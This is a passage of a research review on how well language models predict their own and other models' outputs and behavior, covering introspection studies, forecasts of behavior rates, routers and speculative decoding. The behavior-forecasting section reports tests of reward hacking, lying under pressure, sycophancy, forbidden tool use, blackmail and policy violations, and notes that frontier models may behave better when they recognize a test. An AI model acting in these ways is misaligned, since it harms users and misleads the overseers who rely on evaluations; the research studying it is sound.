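| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

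Two of these models were well above the baseline even before training. But Blandfort and Pawar did not train outsiders on the same targets, so the table does not show whether newer models are also harder for others to predict.

### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model may predict its own behavior well without special access to its own workings. If its predictions are accurate for any model similar to it, they will be most accurate for itself, because no other model is as similar.

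In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. For each pair, they measured how much more probability a model assigns to one sentence than to the other, and asked the model which sentence is better English. They then calculated how well each model's stated preferences matched the measured preferences of every model, including itself.

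Song and colleagues found that a model's statements fitted other models better the more similar those models were to it, with no extra gain when a model was predicting itself. Some of the models were versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Each version's statements fitted the other versions about as well as they fitted its own model.

This does not fully answer Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did not train any model to predict itself, and the 2024 models also did poorly before such training. As further evidence, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict itself and then changed its behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. But similarity could explain this too, since the retrained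 model resembles itself more than its earlier version.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by altering a model's internal state directly. Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. About 20% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept before writing anything that could have revealed it. This is evidence that the model has some real but unreliable access to its internal states. The experiment tested whether the model could report its current state, rather than predict an answer it had yet to give.

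Both sides of the dispute accept that the best predictor of a model's words is the model itself or a very similar one, and this point matters more for Vingean uncertainty than the dispute does. When GPT-4o was used to predict Llama's output, its greater general ability did not make up for the differences between the two models.

### Predicting words and decisions without training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced IntrospectBench, which tests models that have had no special training. In one of its four tasks, a model must predict one word of its answer, from the first to the tenth, without writing the answer first. The prompts are open-ended and different models answer them differently, so general knowledge is of limited use.

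The models named the word correctly between 38% and 60% of the time, and more capable models did not clearly do better. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest. Google's Gemini Flash scored 48% in version 2.0, 56% in 2.5 and 43% in 3. Across the whole benchmark, models predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Naphade and colleagues did not control for similarity as Song and colleagues had, so their result fits either explanation.

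In another task, a model predicts the decision it will reach after a long chain of thought. It reasons about an ethical dilemma ten times, choosing one of two actions each time, and must also predict these choices without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. A model can therefore partly predict the outcome of its reasoning, at least when there are only two options.

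### Predicting rates of behavior

Blandfort and Pawar's main experiments concern predicting how often a model does something, rather than its exact outputs. In one test, a language model acts as an airline's customer service agent, and a simulated customer demands a change that the airline's policy forbids. Each agent attempts each task eight times. If it makes a forbidden change in three of them, its rate is 37.5%. Knowing that rate in advance would not be enough to predict which three attempts would go wrong or what the agent would write in any of them.

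Nine such tests covered 12 models from six companies. Six models were small or mid-sized. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, with and without reasoning. Each test has several conditions, such as different school subjects or customer requests, and a forecaster predicts the model's rate in each one. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a score of 0 means the forecasts don't indicate which conditions have higher rates.

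One forecast simply took the average rate of the other models, without asking the target model anything:

| Test | What the rate measures | Correlation with other models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer that earns more points but that the model believes is wrong | 0.89 |
| Capability | Accuracy in each MMLU subject | 0.83 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a right answer when the user disagrees | 0.67 |
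| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.46 |
| Airline agent, transfers | Handing the customer over to a person | 0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | Favouring some groups of applicants over others | 0.31 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.30 |
| Airline agent, policy | Making a change that the policy forbids | −0.09 |

From these correlations, Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation between conditions is specific to one model:

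own share = 1 − (r / c)².

In these results, r is the correlation with the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation any forecast could reach given the noise in the measurements. The Capability results are noisy because there are only 20 questions per subject, so a correlation of 0.83 is close to the limit. The own share is about 4%, which means the relative difficulty of the subjects is almost the same across models. Someone who knows how other models did in each subject can therefore predict where a new model will do better or worse. For the airline policy test, the own share is about 97%, so finding out which requests will lead a particular agent to break the policy requires testing that agent.

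The 97% is an upper limit, and it is uncertain because it comes from only seven tasks per model. On the separate tasks that Blandfort and Pawar used to develop their methods, the correlation was 0.32, which would put the own share at about 90% or less. Part of that share may also be variation that no forecaster could learn. The difference between the two tests is still very large, and their order was the same in both sets of tasks.

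The results fit the conclusion that outsiders can predict whatever follows from the difficulty of the material, which is the same for everyone, but not what follows from how one company trained its model. They do not fit the broader claim that success is easy to predict and actions are hard, because reward hacking is an action, and other models' rates predicted it better than they predicted accuracy. A likely reason is that the reward-hacking test reuses MMLU questions, so its rates may also depend on how hard each subject is.

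Most of the other 14 forecasting methods involved asking a model. The table gives average correlations over the tests for eight of them.

| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The target's past rates | 0.19 | | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, about the target) |
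| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models, about themselves) |

Models predicted themselves no better than they predicted AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves matched the target model's behavior better than its own answers did. Asking the target which of two situations would make it act raised the correlation to 0.22, while asking how it weighs the values at stake gave 0.09. Running it on invented scenarios of the same kind was much more expensive and reached only 0.14. These results were all well below the other models' average, which scored 0.53 over all nine tests.

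Models predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description. On the sycophancy test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a right answer in any subject. This was false, and because the prediction was the same for every subject, it was useless for telling them apart.

The frontier models did not forecast their own behavior detectably better than the smaller models forecast theirs. Where stronger models did improve, their predictions of AI agents in general improved just as much. The frontier models' behavior was sometimes trivial to predict, though. Blandfort and Pawar had to exclude nine cases in which a model never misbehaved in any condition, because a rate that is always zero has no pattern to forecast. Eight of the nine involved frontier models. The frontier models may also have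 recognized some of the tests and behaved better for that reason.

Training a model to predict its single answers did not help it predict how often it behaves in a given way. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its reports about its own rates of behavior only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model can work out one answer internally as it reads the prompt, but that no single prompt gives it access to how it behaves across many situations.

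### Predicting decisions from beliefs

Knowing what a model believes may make its decisions easier to predict. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher result.

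For each case, they put 16 questions to the model. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient if a missed case is four times as costly as a needless test. They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, that would account for all its answers. Their formula for a yes/no decision is

P(yes) = σ(α + β log(z / (1 − z))),

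where σ turns a number into a probability, as in the Rasch model. The numbers α and β are the same for every case. Together they set the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β sets how sharply it switches between them.

Suppose a model's switching point is a belief of 20%. If β is 4, the model orders the test 90% of the time when its belief is 30%, and 4% when its belief is 10%. If β is 1, the figures are 63% and 31%, so even an observer who knows the model's belief exactly will often be wrong about its decision.

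Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the forecasts ranked the cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The figures were much lower for weak models, whose decisions followed their beliefs only loosely. Weak models also changed their decisions when the same problem was framed as a bet instead of a list of costs, while the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, largely did not. For the best models, forecasts based on one stated probability kept over 90% of the advantage over guessing.

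This is evidence against the claim that models become harder to predict as they grow stronger. The same simple formula predicted actions more accurately when the target model was stronger. The formula contains no information about kidney disease or Werewolf, but relies on the target model behaving consistently, and stronger models are more consistent.

The evidence has two limits. Each decision had only two options, so the model couldn't use the kind of unexpected method that Vingean uncertainty is about. The observer had also already seen the model's other answers to the same case, which included its assessment of the patient or the player, the hardest part to predict. An observer without those answers would have to judge the case as the model does.

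A model's belief can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability given after the same reasoning as a decision was therefore usually a better guide to that decision than one given after different reasoning.

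### How often models give the same answer

The simplest way for one model to predict another's answer is to give its own. How well this works depends on how often the two agree, including when both are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On HuggingFace, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

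Raw agreement is misleading as a measure of similarity, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%. When both were wrong, they would pick the same answer a third of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. Two models with 50% accuracy would have the same κ if they agreed on only 64%. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Goel and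 colleagues found that, even after this correction, models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

In these comparisons the predictor improves along with the target, so they don't show that outputs become easier to predict as models improve. Two models that each get 95% of single-answer questions right must agree on at least 90% of them. This is consistent with the matching inequality, m ≤ 1 + a − p, because a and p rise together. Vinge's principle is about an observer that remains less capable than the system it predicts, so agreement between equally capable models cannot refute it.

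Shared mistakes do change what a weaker predictor can achieve. Suppose again that a predictor gets 40% of the questions right, independently of the target, and offers its own answers as forecasts. But now the predictor and the target give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, as on Helm.

| Target's accuracy | Both right | Same wrong answer | Total matches | Correct forecasts from always predicting success |
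|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 18% | 38% | 50% |
| 95% | 38% | 2% | 40% | 95% |

Without shared mistakes, the totals were 20% and 38%. When shared mistakes are counted, the two targets are about equally easy to match, because the predictor shares more right answers with the stronger target but almost no mistakes. It is much easier to predict whether the stronger target will succeed, but only because its success rate is higher.

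The 60% is an average over all pairs, and a weak predictor may share fewer mistakes with a strong target. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula in which agreement on mistakes depends on each model's accuracy and on the product of the two. Its coefficients imply how agreement changes when the target becomes more accurate by one standard deviation (a typical difference between models) and the predictor stays the same:

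| Predictor's accuracy | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | +8.0 points | +3.6 points |
| Average | +5.4 points | +1.3 points |
| One standard deviation below average | +2.8 points | −1.0 points |
| Two standard deviations below average | +0.2 points | −3.3 points |

Strong predictors share more mistakes with a target as the target improves. Weak predictors show no such increase on Helm, and on HuggingFace they share fewer mistakes as the target improves. We would expect this pattern from Vingean uncertainty, but the effects are small and come from a formula that assumes linear relationships. A stronger target also errs on fewer and harder questions, which may affect agreement in other ways.

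Sharing a model's mistakes helps a predictor foresee the model's answers but makes it worse at judging whether they are right. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, models weaker than the judge got marks that were too high, because the judge counted their shared mistakes as correct. Stronger models got marks that were too low, because they lost credit wherever the judge was wrong. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%. A predictor with the same mistakes as its target could correctly predict what the target will say and still be wrong about whether it will succeed, which is the reverse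 of Vingean uncertainty.

### Changing the predictor and the target separately

No published experiment seems to have been designed to vary the predictor's strength and the target's strength independently while scoring forecasts of the target's outputs. Some studies include parts of this comparison.

In their grammar experiment, Song and colleagues tested every pairing of 21 models and found that larger models' statements matched the measured preferences of other large models especially well. The effect was statistically clear but small, and they attribute it to larger models being better predictors in general. They do not report whether a small model's forecasts got worse as the target model got larger, and the trend claim depends on that comparison.

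*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a tool for predicting success that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from a few known ones and from other models' scores. Models with higher scores were easier to predict. This may partly be a base-rate effect, since a score near 100% leaves little room for error. BenchPress also predicted the newest third of 84 models better when it used data from models released shortly before them than when it used data from the oldest third. A predictor that isn't updated may therefore become less accurate for newer models, even at forecasting average scores.

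The nearest thing to a fixed observer is in Blandfort and Pawar's data. Claude Sonnet 4, which is older and weaker than the frontier models in their study, forecast the behavior of all 12 models from records of their past rates. Averaging their published results by group gives these correlations:

| How Claude Sonnet 4 received the record | Six smaller models | Six frontier models |
|---|---|---|
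| As a series of worked examples | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| As a single block of text | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The frontier models were no harder for the forecaster to predict. This is only weak evidence against the trend claim for rates of behavior, because the groups are small and not every model has a result on every test. The averages also leave out four cases, all from frontier models, in which the model never misbehaved. A forecaster with the record could have predicted these easily.

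## Deployed systems that rely on each kind of prediction

Companies that run language models use both kinds of prediction to save time and money. A *router* predicts which of several models will succeed on a request and sends the request to that model. *Speculative decoding* uses a small model to predict a large model's next words, which lets the large model generate text faster. Measurements of how well these techniques work are also evidence about how predictable language models are.

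### How a router chooses a model

A router is in effect a set of assessors, one for each model in a pool. Researchers train it on every model's graded answers to the same thousands of questions. For each new question, it picks the model with the highest estimated chance of success.

One of the simplest routers uses the *k nearest neighbours* method (kNN). It computes an embedding of the new question, finds the k training questions with the most similar embeddings, and looks up how often each model solved them. If model A solved eight of the ten nearest questions and model B solved six, the router picks A.

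Routers can also account for cost. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each model by (1 − λ)p − λc, where p is its estimated chance of success, c is its cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight given to cost. With λ = 0.2, a model with a 90% chance of success and a cost of 1 scores 0.52. A model with an 80% chance and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.62, so the router picks the cheaper model.

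Two baselines help to judge a router's accuracy. The *best single model* is the one with the highest average accuracy, and always using it requires no information about individual questions. The *oracle* is a perfect router that is given every model's marks in advance, so it succeeds whenever at least one model in the pool does.

### How close routers come to the oracle

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested five routers on a pool of 20 small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies:

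| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% |
| Weakest of the five routers | 61.3% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best of the five routers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

The best router closed only 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Sending each question to the model that did best on its dataset, without reading the question, would have worked slightly better.

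*RouterEval* (2025) puts such figures on another scale by comparing them with a hypothetical router that follows the oracle with probability p and otherwise picks a model at random. The best router in the table corresponds to a p of 0.54, while always using the best single model already corresponds to 0.45.

Li and colleagues also tested routers on 13 larger models, including GPT-5. Several of the routers, including a commercial one from OpenRouter, did no better than the best single model and did not reliably save money at the same accuracy.

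More elaborate routers have not closed the gap. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and kNN was within 0.4 percentage points of the best method on each. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) had also found that kNN matched or beat more complex routers. When the test questions differed from the training questions, kNN lost 2.6 points and the complex methods lost 6.7.

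More training data helped only a little. Lu and colleagues gave eight routers about 300,000 training questions instead of 23,000, used a larger model to compute the embeddings, and trained that model together with the router. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points to 69.4%, which was 13.3 points below the oracle. kNN also reached 69.4% with the same data and embedding model, without training the embedding model.

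The oracle is a demanding standard because it benefits from luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, and no router could know which. To check how much this matters, Lu and colleagues had the nine models in one of their benchmarks answer each question ten times, and counted a model as successful only if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck that varies from one attempt to the next explains little of the gap. (A model that makes the same lucky guess every time would still pass this check.)

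In the same benchmark, about 65% of the gap comes from the 14% of questions that only one to three of the nine models solved. kNN picked a successful model for 34% of these questions, while a random choice would have succeeded 11% to 33% of the time, depending on how many models could solve the question. On questions that four or more models solved, routers picked a failing model only about 7% of the time.

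### Why a good assessor can make a poor router

Routing is harder than predicting whether one model will succeed, because knowing that a question is equally hard for every model doesn't help choose between them. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 questions. Both solve the same 60 and fail the same 20, and each solves a different half of the remaining 20. Each model scores 70%, and an oracle that picks the better model for each question scores 80%.

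Suppose a forecaster can sort the questions perfectly into these three groups but cannot tell which model will solve which of the last 20. Its AUROC for either model is 0.98, which is better than any assessor described earlier. It would average 70% as a router, the same as using either model for every question.

Poor routing is weak evidence against the level claim, because a router optimized only for accuracy has to predict where models differ. A forecaster can rely on the difficulty that models share, and Blandfort and Pawar found that nearly all of the difficulty in school subjects is shared. Lu and colleagues conclude that current routers mainly learn which models are strong overall.

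### Guessing a large model's next words

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single run. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this to speed up a large target model. A small *draft model* proposes a few tokens, and the target model computes its own probability for each of them in one run. The target model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the draft model continues from there.

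The table gives an invented example in which only three words are possible. The target's probability for a word is p, and the draft's is q.

| Next word | Target (p) | Draft (q) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| east | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| west | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.8** |

The draft picks a word x with probability q(x). If the target considers the word at least as likely as the draft does, it always accepts. Otherwise it accepts with probability p(x)/q(x). The chance that the draft proposes x and the target accepts it is therefore

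q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Adding this up over all possible words gives the *acceptance rate*:

α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

This is the overlap between the two probability distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no words in common. In the example it is 0.8, and all the rejections happen when the draft proposes "east", which it does twice as often as the target would.

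After a rejection, the replacement is drawn from the words to which the draft model gave less probability than the target model did, which in this example is only "north". "North" appears 70% of the time, 50% as an accepted proposal and 20% as a replacement, which is the same as when the target model is used alone. The draft model therefore affects how fast text is generated but not the probability of any text.

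An acceptance rate of 80% overstates how often the draft predicts the target's next word. If the two models in the example were sampled independently, their words would match only 44% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1). Someone who always guessed the draft's most probable word, "north", would be right 70% of the time. Acceptance is more frequent because the system keeps the draft's word as often as it can without changing the target's probabilities, rather than checking it against a word already sampled from the target. If both models gave 1% to each of the same 100 words, every proposal would be accepted, but any guess at the next word would be right only 1% of the time.

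The acceptance rate is closer to a measure of ordinary output prediction at temperature 0, where each model always picks its most probable token. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains that the target model then accepts a proposed token only if that token is also the target's most probable one.

### Acceptance rates by draft, task and length

Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates for two large Google models. At temperature 1, the models pick words according to their unmodified probabilities.

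| Target and task | Draft parameters | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (11 billion), translation | 77 million | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| | 250 million | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| | 800 million | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| T5-XXL, news summaries | 77 million | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| | 250 million | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| | 800 million | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| LaMDA (137 billion), conversation | 100 million | 0.61 | 0.57 |
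| | 2 billion | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Larger draft models did better, but one with less than a thousandth of LaMDA's parameters still had more than half of its words accepted. This is partly because language is regular. In translation, a simple table that predicts each word from the previous one had an acceptance rate of about 20%.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) found typical rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models at temperature 1, and estimates that a rate of 0.8 doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

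It is unclear which tasks are easiest for draft models. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) paired a one-billion-parameter draft model with a seven-billion-parameter target model and found acceptance rates of 0.57 for chat, 0.54 for code, 0.53 for reasoning and 0.52 for mathematics. *Exstill* (2026), which covers five target models, some with a trillion parameters, reports nearly the opposite order, with longer runs of accepted words in mathematics and code than in conversation. How easy a task is to draft may therefore depend as much on the models as on the task itself.

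Acceptance rates can be very high for reasoning models. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, Meng (2026) used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the draft model for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition mathematics. The acceptance rate was about 0.92, and slightly higher in the second half of a chain of thought than in the first.

Meng found that rejections were concentrated on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The target accepted 79% of these words when the draft proposed them, compared with at least 93% of numbers and mathematical operators. With a draft from another model family, the rate for these words fell to 44%.

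Some drafts do get worse as the text gets longer. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) tested drafts trained specially for the job. On competition mathematics, each run of the target produced an average of 3.7 tokens over the first 10,000 tokens and 1.5 over the last 10,000. Meng, whose drafts had no such training, cites the explanation that specially trained drafts learn from texts much shorter than the ones they later predict. If so, the decline comes from the drafts' training and does not mean that long reasoning is inherently harder to predict.

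### A larger target with the same draft

Testing the trend claim requires keeping the draft model the same while the target model gets stronger. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) measured many such combinations on a test of completing everyday descriptions. The table gives the acceptance rates for two of the draft models.

| Target | OPT-125M as draft | Qwen1.5-0.5B as draft |
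|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| OPT-30B | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| OPT-66B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.57 | 0.65 |

With both draft models, larger OPT targets were easier to predict, but the largest Qwen targets were harder to predict than the smallest. The effect of target size therefore depended on the target's family, not the draft's.

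Bozorgkhoo and Molybog also fitted a formula relating the acceptance rate to each model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. According to the formula, lowering the target's perplexity from 15 to 10 reduces the acceptance rate by about 0.065. Since lower perplexity means a better model, this is some evidence that better models are harder to predict. But the formula may largely reflect a difference between OPT and the other families, because OPT targets have the highest perplexities and include the easiest targets to predict. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog find no consistent trend when the draft stays the same.

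The results are probably mixed because a larger model may have learned things that its draft has not, which lowers the overlap, but may also write more regularly, which raises it. *Exstill* attributes differences between its targets partly to such regularity. These acceptance rates also lack a baseline for each target, such as the rate for a table of word pairs, so they can't show whether the drafts became better at predicting OPT or OPT became more regular.

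### From the next word to the whole answer

Even a very high acceptance rate does not make the whole answer predictable, because the target corrects the draft at every step. Predicting the whole answer in advance is much harder, since without those corrections one early mistake can make the rest of the prediction useless.

If each word independently has an 80% chance of acceptance, the chance that 100 words in a row are accepted is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. At Meng's rate of 92%, it is about 1 in 4,200. A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, so the chance that every word is accepted can be much smaller still.

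Real steps are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. In an extreme case, the target model might accept every word in 80% of answers and none in the rest. The average acceptance rate and the chance of 100 acceptances in a row would then both be 80%.

A measurement without corrections suggests that real models are far from that extreme. *Distributed Speculative Inference (DSI)* (2024) estimates acceptance rates by having the draft and target models each write alone, then counting how many tokens match before the first difference. For two StarCoder models, which write computer code, the estimated rate was 93%. By the paper's formula, this corresponds to an average of only about 13 matching tokens in texts of 256 tokens.

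In the ADeLe study, Meng's target model solved 56% of the questions and the draft model solved 35%, so their final answers must have differed on at least 21% of them. Meng used different questions, but the comparison suggests that two models can agree closely on each next word and still often reach different answers.

Word-by-word comparison can also make answers look less predictable than they are. "The answer is 12" and "We get 12" differ from the first word but give the same answer. Similarly, coding agents' repeated runs on a task diverge almost immediately but usually have the same result. To test whether a draft can predict the target's answer, researchers would have to let the draft finish without corrections and compare its final answer with the target's. Kim and colleagues measured this kind of agreement on multiple-choice questions.

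### What the two records can be compared on

An acceptance rate of 80% measures the overlap of probabilities for one word, with no baseline subtracted, whereas the 17% of the gap that the best router closed is an improvement over a strong baseline in choosing between models. The tasks also differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that output is easier to predict than success.

The commercial value of each technique is also a poor guide to how accurate its forecasts are. When a draft guesses wrong, the target replaces the word and a little computing time is lost, but a wrong guess by a router can give the user a wrong answer. Speculative decoding can therefore be useful even with very poor forecasts. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that the table of word pairs, with its acceptance rate of 0.20, would make translation 1.25 times as fast.

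Acceptance rates provide some evidence on the trend claim for predicting output, but only for the next word, and the direction of the trend varies by model family. The routing benchmarks provide almost no evidence on the claim for predicting success, because they score the router's choices across the whole pool of models rather than its forecasts for each model.

Researchers could run a better test with Lu and colleagues' data, which includes nine models' answers to about 310,000 questions and the marks those answers received. They could use kNN to predict each model's success and compare its AUROC for weaker and stronger models. They could also use the answers of the smallest model, which has about 4 billion parameters, to forecast the other eight models' answers.
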